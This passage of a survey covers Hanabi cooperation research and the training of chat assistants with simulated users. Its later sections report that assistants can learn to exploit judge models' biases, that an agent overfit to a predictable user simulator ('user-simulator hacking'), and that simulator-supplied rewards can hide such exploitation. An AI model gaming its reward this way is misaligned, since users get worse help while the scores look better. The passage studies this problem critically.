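The challenge also included DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training for Hanabi. In two-player games, it averaged 5.43 when the prompt described only the current position and 9.91 when the prompt also explained the conventions used on hanab.live. In three-player games, it averaged 14.38 and 14.62, more than any of the trained agents in the table. Each average comes from only 100 games.

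Later tests suggest that the early scores depended heavily on the prompt. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models, each teamed with copies of itself. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points in two-player games, compared with about 6 in an earlier benchmark. The best models reached 15 to 18. We cannot compare these results directly with those from the challenge, because teams kept their points after losing all their lives and none of the models played with the human proxies. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

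When Ramesh and colleagues mixed different models in a team, the score was reliably between what the weaker and the stronger model achieved with copies of themselves. By contrast, self-play agents from separate training runs often score far worse together than either does with copies of itself. Language models may avoid this drop because they learned from similar human text, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

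### Whom the proxies represent

The games on hanab.live follow the H-Group conventions, a set of techniques that one community publishes and teaches. Players learn and combine different ones, so the recordings contain several styles. But someone who learned Hanabi with friends may know none of them, so an agent that does well with the proxies could still confuse that person.

The recordings also overrepresent games that went well. The released two-player games average 23.37 points, and none scored below 13. Bard and colleagues noticed that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach. Recordings of completed games therefore contain few examples of people recovering from serious mistakes, though an agent's partner may often have to do this. Dizdarević and colleagues write that the proxies still need testing in games with real people.

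### When people prefer the lower-scoring partner

Score is also only one measure of a good partner. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. Twenty-nine people played three games with each, without knowing which was which. The researchers had expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

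Scores with Other-Play and SmartBot did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and found it more reliable. The three people who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play all preferred SmartBot as strongly as the survey allowed. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did for teamwork and comfort, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Experts expect a hint to have a certain meaning and notice when their partner ignores it. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some participants reported a low mental workload with Other-Play because they had given up trying to cooperate with it.

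A larger study by the same group, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), partly checks the challenge's ranking. Its 241 participants played four games with each of two agents, drawn from a set of eight. Off-belief agents received some of the highest teamwork ratings and scored higher with people than Other-Play did. The human proxies ranked these two methods in the same order. Testing with a varied pool of Hanabi agents would have been misleading about play with people, because Other-Play averaged 16.4 with that pool and the level 4 off-belief agent averaged 13.5.

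Other-Play and SmartBot received similar ratings this time, so people's strong preference for SmartBot in 2021 may have depended on who took part. The link between score and preference was weak again. The correlation between a team's score and the person's rating was 0.20, excluding an agent that played at random, so score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

Obvious mistakes seem to have mattered to people. Participants could press a button when they thought their partner's last move was questionable. Of the presses that came after the agent played a card, 43% were for a card the agent should already have known was unplayable. Siu and colleagues also point out that an agent trained on human games probably doesn't capture how people change their effort or strategy after losing trust in a partner.

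### Measuring conventions

Neither scores nor ratings identify the conventions that a pair is using. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, proposed a measure based on how often a played card fails. For each card, they calculate the probability of failure from the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate:

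gap = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ, over N played cards,

where pᵢ is the calculated probability that card i fails, and yᵢ is 1 if it did fail and 0 if it did not.

Suppose hints have shown that a card is red or blue and that its number is between 2 and 5. The red pile has reached 1 and the blue pile 3, so only the red 2 and the blue 4 are playable. Eight unseen cards fit the hints: one red 2, two blue 4s and five that can't be played. Based on the hints alone, playing the card has a 5/8, or 62.5%, chance of failing. If players in such situations failed only 10% of the time, the gap would be 52.5 percentage points, and they must have learned something from their partner's choice of hints beyond what the hints literally said.

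Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the record of the game, and the partner's choices carry no information beyond their literal content. In about two million simulated plays that met these conditions, the gap was −0.01 points.

A partner who tends to hint playable cards produces a positive gap even if the player follows a fixed rule of playing whatever the partner hints, so a positive gap does not prove that the players share a convention. A gap of zero does not rule out conventions either, because an agent that plays only cards it is certain about always has one.

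The measure suits off-belief learning well, since level 1 agents learn to take hints literally and each later level adds meanings based on the level below. The table compares people on hanab.live with agents from five levels, each playing with copies of itself.

| Players | Predicted failure rate | Actual failure rate | Convention gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.57 |
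| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.68 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.16 |

Higher-level agents play cards that look riskier on a literal reading, yet they fail less often than level 1. People take the most literal risk and have the largest gap between that risk and their actual failure rate. Even so, they averaged 18.52 points in these games, while level 5 averages 24.16. The human gap comes from 9,017 plays by 155 people in a community that teaches its conventions, so casual players would probably have a smaller one.

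The gap also depends on the partner. In older recordings of 228 people playing with rule-based agents, the cards people chose had a similar literal risk with each agent, between 38% and 41%. People's plays failed 14.4% of the time with an agent that picked hints by what it wanted the person to do next and read the person's hints the same way. They failed 34.4% of the time with an agent that gave informative hints without considering intent. People could use the intention behind a hint, when there was one, even if they had never agreed on a convention with their partner.

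### Conventions that people and agents share

Fukushima and Puphal broke down the gap between predicted and actual failure rates by situation to find which conventions people and off-belief agents share. The most important is treating a colour hint as a signal to play the card. A colour hint doesn't give the card's number, so playing the card immediately is risky if the hint is taken literally. When level 5 does this, the predicted failure rate is 41.1% and the actual rate is 0.8%. This 40.3-point gap makes up three quarters of level 5's total gap, and the equivalent gap for people is 40.9 points.

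The agents derived this rule level by level from random play, while people learned it from their community. The overlap is a likely reason an off-belief agent did so well with the human proxies without any human data. Much of the overlap appears at early levels, since people are not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2 in the situations where both groups use similar conventions.

A higher-level agent can be a worse partner for a lower-level one. Level 1 scores 21.09 with a copy of itself but only 19.33 with level 5, because level 5 infers more from level 1's hints than they convey. When level 5 plays a card immediately after a colour hint, the play fails 13.3% of the time if the hint came from level 1 and about 1% of the time if it came from a copy of level 5. An agent trained to play with experts could make the same mistake with a beginner who means hints literally.

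### Hints about a different card

People and agents differ most on hints that point to one card but mean the partner should play another, as in the finesse convention described earlier. On hanab.live, people sometimes responded to a colour hint by immediately playing a card that no hint had pointed to. If the hints had carried only their literal meaning, 69.6% of these 193 plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did.

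The table covers all plays that came immediately after a hint about a different card.

| Type of hint | Share of people's plays | Share of level 5's plays | People's gap | Level 5's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 2.64% | 0.28% | 61.3 | 13.7 |
| Number | 1.33% | 0.19% | 41.1 | 10.3 |

At every level of off-belief learning, agents seldom make these plays, and they make them far less often than people do. When an agent does make one, hints have usually already partly or fully identified the card. The same difference appears in the games that Dizdarević and colleagues released, which come from the same community but do not overlap with the first set.

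Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the training method may be unable to produce the finesse, a hint about one card that makes a partner play another. If no agent at an earlier level gives such hints, an agent at the next level has no reason to learn to interpret them. If so, adding more levels would not help, and an agent would have to learn the finesse from people or from a different kind of training.

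People also use conventions over more of the game than level 5 does. In the first five turns, people's gap is 18.3 points and level 5's is 6.8. Players who start with shared rules can use them from the first hint. The gaps peak at similar values in the middle of the game, 39.2 for people and 36.7 for level 5, and people's gap is larger again near the end.

### Blocking a convention

A large gap shows that a team uses a convention, but not how much the team depends on it. To test that dependence, Fukushima and Puphal blocked certain plays by level 5 agents, so an agent about to make one had to take its next-best action instead.

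The researchers first prevented both players from playing a card immediately after a colour hint about it. The average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, but the agents still treated the colour hint as a signal to play and made many of the blocked plays a turn later. When the researchers banned playing any card that had received only colour hints, however long the agent waited, the score fell by 5.77 points and the gap shrank to 3.5.

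They also tested narrower situations, such as playing the newest card right after a colour hint. Blocking plays in the situation that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by 0.39 points. Blocking random plays equally often lowered it by 0.27, so most of the loss came from blocking plays at all rather than from losing the convention.

Blocking the eight largest contributors one at a time lowered the score by a total of 0.77 points, while blocking all eight together lowered it by 1.84. The agents can usually get the same message across in another situation, so the loss is larger when those alternatives are blocked too. We therefore cannot tell how important a convention is from its gap alone. The agents also had no chance to retrain, which might have reduced the loss.

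### What a clone keeps

The missing finesse matters for any test that uses clones in place of people. Fukushima and Puphal trained one clone on 1,700 of the released human games and another on a similar number of level 5's games. Neither could reliably play a full game with a copy of itself. The human clone scored 0 every time, and the level 5 clone scored 0 in 97% of games. The researchers therefore paired each clone with a frozen level 5 agent and measured the gap on the clone's plays.

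The human clone had learned the common colour-hint rule. When it played its newest card immediately after a colour hint about that card, its gap was 59.9 points, slightly above level 5's 56.8. But after a colour hint about a different card, its gap was −5.7, compared with 61.3 for people. It had also learned that people sometimes play a newest card that no hint has pointed to, but not when they do so, and 95.5% of its own plays of this kind failed.

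The clone of level 5 kept most of its source's pattern, so the small dataset damaged some conventions more than others. The human clone lost the rare ones, such as playing a newest card without a hint. Those plays make up only 1.1% of the released human games, so a clone has few examples to learn from.

The partner may have caused part of the loss. Level 5 does not use hints about one card to signal another, so a person who expected a finesse from it would also play the wrong card. Testing the clone with a partner that gives such hints would show more clearly whether it has forgotten how to respond to them.

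Nobody has measured the convention gap of the challenge's own proxies. They learned from far more games than this clone and then improved through self-play, so they may have kept the finesse. The clones of level 5 matched the original steadily better as their training data grew, up to 20,000 games. If the proxies lost the finesse, the challenge would give too high a score to agents that cannot follow it, including the off-belief agent at the top of the two-player table.

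## Language-model assistants: training with simulated users

A chat assistant's partner is the person typing to it. Many requests take several turns, as the user adds details, corrects mistakes or changes their mind. Training an assistant for this can take 100,000 conversations, too many to hold with people, so developers use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. They usually keep the simulator fixed during training, so the assistant learns a best response to a model of a human, as Carroll and colleagues' agent did in Overcooked.

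### How the training works

For each conversation, the simulator receives a goal, such as making a text more concise. The assistant sees only the messages, as it would with a real user. The two models take turns until the simulator ends the conversation or they reach a limit. The assistant then receives a reward for the conversation.

A common training algorithm, GRPO, runs several conversations from the same starting point and compares their rewards. Conversation i gets the advantage

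Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where Rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If three conversations earn 5, 7 and 9, their advantages are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Training then makes the assistant's words in the third conversation more likely and those in the first less likely. As in the 2017 negotiation study, freezing one side keeps the two models from drifting into a private language, but the assistant can still learn to rely on the simulator's quirks.

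The reward can come from several sources. In open-ended conversations, another language model usually scores how well the assistant served the user's goal. In customer service tasks, a program can check whether the assistant made the right changes to a database. The simulator itself can also rate the assistant.

### An experiment that varied only the simulator

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant, with 3 billion parameters, and changed nothing but the simulator. They built four simulators from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

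- The basic role-playing simulator followed a prompt to act as a user who is vague at first and sometimes makes mistakes.
- The second simulator opened with a real user's first message and role-played the rest.
- The third also received a random persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.
- The fourth was a clone. The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict users' messages in about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with OpenAI's models. It also opened with a real first message.

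Two judge models scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and the average was the reward. Training with the basic role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100.

The researchers then recruited 283 people through Prolific to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person worked with two assistants side by side for at least five turns, choosing the better reply each time and continuing from it. In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

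| Assistant | Compared with | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-play | Original assistant | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | Original assistant | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | Trained with basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator greatly increased the assistant's reward but brought no measurable benefit to people. Participants often found this assistant thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points. They described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and more aware of context, though some found its replies too long.

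The study with people did not include the two stronger role-playing simulators. The basic simulator also wrote its own opening messages, while the fine-tuned simulator used real ones, which could explain part of the difference.

### Personas, simulator size and type of task

Suh and colleagues compared all four simulators on WildBench, a set of 1,024 held-out WildChat conversations. The assistant wrote the next reply in each conversation, and judge models not used in training checked it against a list of about 11 requirements.

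| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Real openings and personas together gave almost two thirds of the improvement that the fine-tuned simulator gave. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still beat the one trained with personas in 58.5% of comparisons. WildBench may slightly favour the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, because that simulator learned from other conversations in the collection WildBench draws on.

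A larger role-playing model did not clearly help. When the role-playing simulators used personas, the assistant met 57.5% of the requirements after training with a newer 14-billion-parameter model and 59.2% with a 32-billion-parameter one. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently but not more like a typical user. After training with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the assistant met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements. Only the largest fine-tuned simulator made a clear difference, but even the smallest did slightly better than the largest role-playing one.

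The type of task mattered too. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met a larger share of requirements than the one trained with basic role-play, by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing, 11.8 in role-playing tasks and 10.2 in editing. In mathematics and coding, the differences were not statistically significant. Success in those tasks depends largely on finding a correct answer, and training with a more realistic user probably does little to help with that.

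### Swapping simulators after training

Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with simulators it had not trained with, much as cross-play pairs agents from separate runs. They added a second fine-tuned simulator, which was trained on later WildChat conversations and not used to train any assistant. The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100. Scores in different rows are not comparable, because some simulators are easier to satisfy.

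| Simulator in the test | Original assistant | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did at least as well as the others when tested with role-playing simulators it hadn't trained with. The assistants trained with role-playing simulators did worse than it with the fine-tuned simulator, and they fell further behind in longer conversations, because later messages became harder to answer and they had no practice with them.

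The assistant trained with basic role-play gained 12 points with the fine-tuned simulator, but people did not prefer it to the original. The judges that produced these scores also supplied the training reward, so some of the gain may come from the assistant exploiting their biases, such as favouring longer replies, just as it can exploit a frozen partner. The people also did only writing tasks, while the simulated conversations covered many topics.

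Suh and colleagues trained only assistants with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial models, and tested them only in English. A stronger assistant might gain less from practicing with a realistic simulated user, or it might be better at finding the simulator's weaknesses.

The fine-tuned simulator sometimes repeated its previous message, so the researchers made it try again when it did. As training changes the assistant, the conversations also become less like those the simulator learned from. The simulator's replies may then become unrealistic, and the assistant can learn to exploit them, just as an Overcooked agent can exploit the errors a clone makes in situations its training data didn't cover.

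### Simulator hacking

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, call this problem user-simulator hacking and tested for it directly. Their agents handle requests such as booking a business trip by looking up and changing records in a database. A program compares the database with the correct final version. Progress after turn t is

Pₜ = 1 − D(sₜ, s*) / D(s₀, s*),

where D counts the rows that differ, s₀ is the database at the start, sₜ is the database after turn t and s* is the target. If four rows differ at the start and the agent corrects one, P rises from 0 to 0.25. The agent succeeds only if no differences remain. Training also penalises single actions that break a rule or move the database away from the target.

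An agent cannot earn this reward just by sounding helpful to a judge. But it depends on the simulator for information about the request, so the simulator's habits can still affect how easily the agent succeeds.

The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user, at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. If a model chooses one word 60% of the time and another 40% of the time at a temperature of 1.0, it chooses the first 98% of the time at 0.1. The simulated user was therefore nearly deterministic at 0.1.

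The agent trained with this predictable simulator earned higher rewards and reached them sooner. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, with GPT-4.1 simulating the user. The retail score of the agent trained at 0.1 peaked at around 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The score of the agent trained at 1.0 held steady or improved, and eventually overtook it. Neither agent's score declined when DeepSeek-V3.2, the training simulator, simulated the user in the test, so testing only with that model would have missed the drop.

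Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first agent learned phrasings that reliably drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek. They infer this from the rewards and test scores, and do not identify such phrasings in the conversations. The higher training reward is weak evidence, since a more predictable user may be easier to serve. The later fall with GPT-4.1 is stronger evidence, because it means further training made the agent worse with a different user. The agent may have learned to draw out hints, or it may only have become used to one way of phrasing requests. Like the Go attackers, it did best against the frozen program it had trained with.

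The experiment shows that a fairly large agent can overfit to its simulator, but it compared only two temperatures of one training simulator, and no people took part. The main LOGIGEN agent, trained at a temperature of 1.0, raised its success rate on τ²-bench from 40.7% to 79.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 also played the user in that test, so the agent's success rate with people could be quite different.

### How simulated users differ from people

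In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They then had 31 simulators play the customer in the same tasks, with the same agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

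| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tend to supply all the details at once. A person may ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulator adds an email address, an order number and a date. The agent then gets little practice asking for missing information. People also complained more directly, while simulators often responded to a problem by politely trying something else.

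To compare simulators, the researchers scored each behaviour by

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate. GPT-4o's politeness, for example, scores about 48. They combined these scores with measures of how often the agent succeeded and how the simulator rated it. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

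Four models fine-tuned to simulate users or sound human did no better, scoring between 46.9 and 67.2. One of them, UserLM-8B, was trained on WildChat in much the same way as Suh and colleagues' simulator, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. τ-bench gives the simulated customer long, detailed instructions, and Suh and colleagues had warned that a simulator trained on short descriptions of a user's goal would struggle to follow them. These results therefore do not contradict those from writing tasks.

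Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings to make it behave more like a person. Some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The human customers in their study were also playing a role, so customers with real orders and money at stake might behave differently.

The study also found that database rewards often disagreed with people's judgments. People rated 70.6% of the zero-reward conversations as successful, and 33% of the full-reward conversations as failures or only partial successes. Some of this disagreement may come from known errors in τ-bench. Even so, an agent can match the target database without giving the user what they wanted.

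### Coding and writing

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with WildChat users. A language model described how each user made requests, gave background information and reacted to replies. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 groups and measured how much the distributions of real and simulated users across the groups differed. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

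| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8B | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.469 | 0.615 |

Every simulator differed from real users much more than real users differed from one another, and the gap was larger in writing than in coding. This may help explain why Suh and colleagues found that a realistic simulator helped most in writing tasks. Larger models were not reliably more like real users.

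UserLM-8B came closest in writing, but its WildChat training data may have included some of the test conversations. HumanLM-opinion matched the best commercial models in coding but scored lowest of the four fine-tuned models on Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks. Developers therefore need to check a simulator in the setting where the assistant will train.

### Simulators built for training

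*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter user simulator built at Meta for training agents. The simulator learned from human conversations, some with users' own accounts of why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. Reinforcement learning then taught it 13 awkward habits seen in real users, such as hiding what they want, gradually changing their requirements or refusing to clarify a request.

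The researchers froze this simulator and trained an agent with it. They trained another agent in the same way with GPT-5.5 as the user, then tested both agents in eight environments with nine simulators that neither had encountered before. The agent trained with the purpose-built simulator scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. Its lead ranged from 1.5 to 4.6 points.

A coaching method raised the average to 31.1. After each conversation, another model reads the simulator's private thoughts and next message, then writes a note on how the agent could have served the user better. Training gives more weight to words in the agent's reply that would have been more likely if the agent had seen the note. The agent does not receive these notes after training. Because the thoughts come from a simulator, the coaching can also pass on the simulator's mistakes about people.

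Phan and colleagues did not test the agents with people. Their evidence that the simulator makes τ-bench about as hard as people do also calls for some caution. They report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading commercial models played the user. Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% success rate with people for an older agent, GPT-5.2. If both figures come from the same conversations, the gap between human and simulated users may be partly due to the stronger agent being used only with the simulated ones.

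### When the simulator supplies the reward

Real users seldom say what they think of a reply. In WildChat conversations labelled by Gemini 3.1 Pro, users criticised the assistant in 14% of turns and praised it in 1%. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues therefore trained simulators to write a private evaluation before each message (*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, 2026). The evaluation includes a thought about the last reply, a rating from 1 to 5 and a note on whether the assistant followed the instructions. The rating can serve as the training reward without a separate judge.

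The simulators learned from evaluations that Gemini wrote after reading what real users said next, so the ratings are a model's guesses about people's opinions. In 909 conversations that people had rated, the 4-billion-parameter simulator's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.38, compared with 0.24 for a role-playing model of the same size.

The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with 4-billion-parameter simulators and tested it on WildBench. Before training, it met 28.8% of the requirements.

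| Simulator | Source of reward | Requirements met | Computing operations (×10¹⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | Judge | 39.8% | 5.26 |
| Role-playing | Simulator | 40.5% | 2.10 |
| Fine-tuned | Judge | 40.6% | 5.29 |
| Fine-tuned with evaluations | Judge | 41.1% | 5.48 |
| Fine-tuned with evaluations | Simulator | 41.4% | 2.45 |

The clear advantage is that removing the 14-billion-parameter judge cut the computing required by more than half. The differences in quality are small, with standard deviations of up to about one point. With a judge supplying the reward, the fine-tuned simulator beat role-play by only 0.8 points. Suh and colleagues had found a gap of almost 5 points when both kinds of simulator used real openings, but their simulators and assistant were larger.

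Using one model as both user and judge could make exploitation harder to notice. If the assistant finds replies that the simulator overrates, no separate judge can correct the reward during training. Naous and colleagues did not test their assistants with people, so it is unclear whether the assistants learned such replies.

### Mixed simulators and real users

Training an assistant with several different simulators would resemble training with a partner population, but the evidence for this approach is still indirect. Mehri and colleagues found that combining two simulators with complementary habits came closer to the range of real users than either did alone, but they did not train an assistant with the mixture. Suh and colleagues added variety with personas, and LOGIGEN did so with a higher temperature. Both changes gave better results with unfamiliar simulators. As a next step, Zeng and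 colleagues propose using different underlying models as users, along with personas and random interruptions.

Suh and colleagues also propose collecting new conversations between people and the partly trained assistant, then retraining the simulator on them. This would show the simulator how people respond to the assistant's new habits, but it brings back some of the expense that simulation avoids. A cheaper option is to start from the middle of real conversations and simulate only a few turns, so the simulator's errors have less time to build up. But an assistant trained this way may not learn to ask an early question whose benefit comes only several turns later.
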